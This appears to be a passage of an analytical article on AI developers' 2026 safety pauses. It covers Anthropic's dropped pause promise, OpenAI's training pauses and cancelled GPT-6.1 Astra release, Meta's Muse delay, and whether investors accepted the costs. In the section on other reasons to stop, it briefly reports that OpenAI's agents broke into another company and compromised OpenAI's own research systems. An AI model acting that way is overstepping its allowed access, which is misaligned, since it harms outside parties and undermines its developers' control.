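In February 2026 Anthropic made its own future safety delays less likely. It had promised in its Responsible Scaling Policy, first published in 2023, to pause if it lacked adequate safeguards for a model. The version that took effect on 24 February dropped that promise, and Anthropic would no longer pause unless it had a significant lead over its competitors, according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026). Anthropic argued that if a careful developer stops alone, less careful ones set the pace. The danger is that every developer can use this argument to justify continuing as long as the others continue.

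Earlier versions of the policy required the board to approve changes after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust. The trust therefore could not veto changes, and its advice does not appear to be public. It had not yet appointed a majority of the board. No investor seems to have publicly asked for the change or opposed it. Anthropic's valuation was about $350bn three months before the change and about $1.5tn at its November listing, but its revenue was growing so fast that the rise can't be attributed to the new policy.

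By August the two companies had publicly taken different positions. While OpenAI announced its pauses, Anthropic published a 186-page report concluding that its most capable models needed no pause if it followed the safeguards in the report, according to Axios. On 31 August, in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), Anthropic disclosed that it had halted outside cyber evaluations and paused its riskier training environments for several weeks. A training environment is a practice setting for a model, such as a simulated computer network. The pause is compatible with the report because Anthropic stopped particular exercises, not the training of whole models. Anthropic has not said publicly whether its board took part in the decision.

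Dario Amodei went further on 12 September, writing in an essay, "We must slow the pace at which we improve the capabilities of AI models". His proposals included giving outside evaluators the same access as employees. But he wrote that pacing "does not mean halting model training or technical progress", according to The Indian Express (2026). Altman and Elon Musk agreed with him, and Demis Hassabis, who leads Google DeepMind, said the direction was right but the details needed work. Amodei did not name any model in the essay that Anthropic would hold back, and the company went on preparing its listing.

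On the day of the listing, Amodei promised to take as long as necessary to be confident that Anthropic's systems were safe, and added, "We will not bend to either business or political pressure," according to Hindustan Times. This promise sounds stricter than the February policy because it has no exception for competition. Under the policy, Anthropic could continue with a model that still lacked safeguards if a rival were about to overtake it. The board has formal authority over the policy, and Anthropic has already withdrawn one written promise to pause.

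The buyers who paid $83 a share had read the prospectus, which warned of decisions against their financial interests, so his promise can't have surprised them much. But they committed their money before he made it, so their purchase is better evidence that they accepted the warning than that they accepted the promise.

### Meta's delay

Mark Zuckerberg said in September that Meta had delayed a model in its Muse series over safety and security concerns, according to ETV Bharat's *Zuckerberg Says Meta Delayed Muse AI Launch Over Safety Concerns* (2026). He cited the delay to suggest that the industry didn't need a general slowdown, because companies could hold back a model when they had reason to.

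Zuckerberg controls most of Meta's votes, so other investors could not have stopped him from delaying the model. Meta also earns most of its money from advertising, so it can wait for a model more easily than a company that mainly sells models. Its share price would be a poor measure of what the delay cost, because the August settlement with the states and the autumn fall in technology shares also affected the price.

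### The delays compared

No investor is publicly on record for or against any particular delay below. "Not public" means the company has not disclosed the fact and no reliable report includes it.

| What the company held back | For how long | Who decided | Funding or price afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI: reinforcement learning on models for release | Two weeks in summer | Announced by management; board's part not public | Share buyback of nearly $7bn at $852bn, the March valuation |
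| OpenAI: its largest training run | Until 28 August; start date not public | Same | Same |
| OpenAI: training of its most capable models | 20 September to 1 October | Same | About $11bn raised by 6 November at $1.25tn |
| OpenAI: GPT-6.1 Astra | Release cancelled | Explained by the head of safety systems; committee's part not public | Same |
| OpenAI: stock market listing | Until 2027 or later | Announced by Altman; board's part not public | Same; $35bn from Amazon still conditional |
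| Anthropic: riskier training environments | Several weeks | Not public | Listed in November at about $1.5tn |
| Meta: a Muse model | Not public | Announced by Zuckerberg; board's part not public | Effect can't be separated from other news |

Jensen Huang, the chief executive of Nvidia, came closest to voicing an investor's objection. Nvidia agreed in March to put $30bn into OpenAI. Huang called warnings that AI could drive humanity to extinction "doomsday narratives", according to CBS News, but he was not talking about OpenAI's decision to shelve a model. Nvidia also sells the chips that developers train on, so a general slowdown could hurt it both as a supplier and as a shareholder.

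Investors' public silence doesn't show what they said in private. Funds rarely publicly criticise a company whose shares they hold, and several that joined OpenAI's autumn funding round declined to comment even on the investment.

### Did investors accept the delays, or barely notice them?

An investor meaningfully accepts a delay if she knows it will cost her a lot and stays invested anyway. The investors in OpenAI's autumn round, who included SoftBank, Coatue and T. Rowe Price, knew about the pauses and the shelved model but still invested at a valuation 47% above March's. This is evidence that a few short delays don't deter investors.

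But these delays probably cost them little. The discounting used for the six-month hold gives a rough estimate of the cost of the timing alone. At 8.5% a year, completely stopping a company worth $1.25tn for 11 days would reduce its value by about 0.25%, or $3bn, compared with 4%, or $50bn, for a six-month stop. Even the $3bn is probably too high, because OpenAI's customers could keep using and paying for its existing models during the September pause.

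The delays did no visible damage to OpenAI's sales. Interfax-Ukraine reported that the company's revenue rose by about half in the third quarter, to $10bn, although that quarter included the August pauses, the delay to GPT-6.1 Astra and most of the September pause. Revenue might have grown faster without them. The cost of shelving Astra would appear only from October, and the release of other models would partly hide it.

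Investors have not yet faced a delay as long as the one in the hypothetical case. A better test of their reaction would be a developer that withheld its main model for two quarters, told investors how much revenue it expected to lose, and then tried to raise money.

### Other reasons to stop

Security failures explain the July and August pauses at least as well as concern for the public does. OpenAI's agents had broken into another company and compromised OpenAI's own research systems. A board that cared only about stockholders would also have stopped the training.

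OpenAI may have had little legal choice over Astra, because its framework required safeguards during development and continuing without them could have broken California's law on safety frameworks. Political pressure was also growing, and by August Senator Bernie Sanders was threatening action in the Senate, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI slows AI development after rogue agents raise alarms* (2026). These explanations fit the shelving of GPT-6.1 Astra less well, since Jain described a model that had missed OpenAI's own standard.

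A shortage of computing power may also have made slowing down more attractive. In September OpenAI stopped accepting new subscribers to its $200 ChatGPT Pro plan because so many people were using Astra (Siddiqui, 2026, *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible*). Pausing training could free some chips for paying customers. But demand for Astra can't explain the August pauses, which came before its release, and OpenAI has not said that it moved any chips from training to customers.

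A company that delays loses fewer customers when its rivals slow down too. Siddiqui reports that Altman talked to OpenAI's staff in September about a joint pause. In August, though, OpenAI stopped while Anthropic was saying it didn't need to. Helen Toner, one of the directors who dismissed Altman in 2023, thought OpenAI was right to hold back its model in September. But she doubted any developer could be trusted to weigh the risks as the public would want with a competitor "breathing down their neck", according to WBOI's *OpenAI stops training latests models, citing safety concerns* (2026).

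Plentiful private money is probably the main reason OpenAI could afford to wait. Friar told staff in August that the $122bn raised in March "gives us flexibility". Excluding Amazon's conditional $35bn, the remaining $87bn would cover about two years of operating losses at the third-quarter rate of $10.9bn a quarter, before the cost of building data centres. Even an 11-day pause would have alarmed a developer with three months' cash. Anthropic now has a similar cushion of about $79.4bn from its listing, though it has promised its computing suppliers far more.
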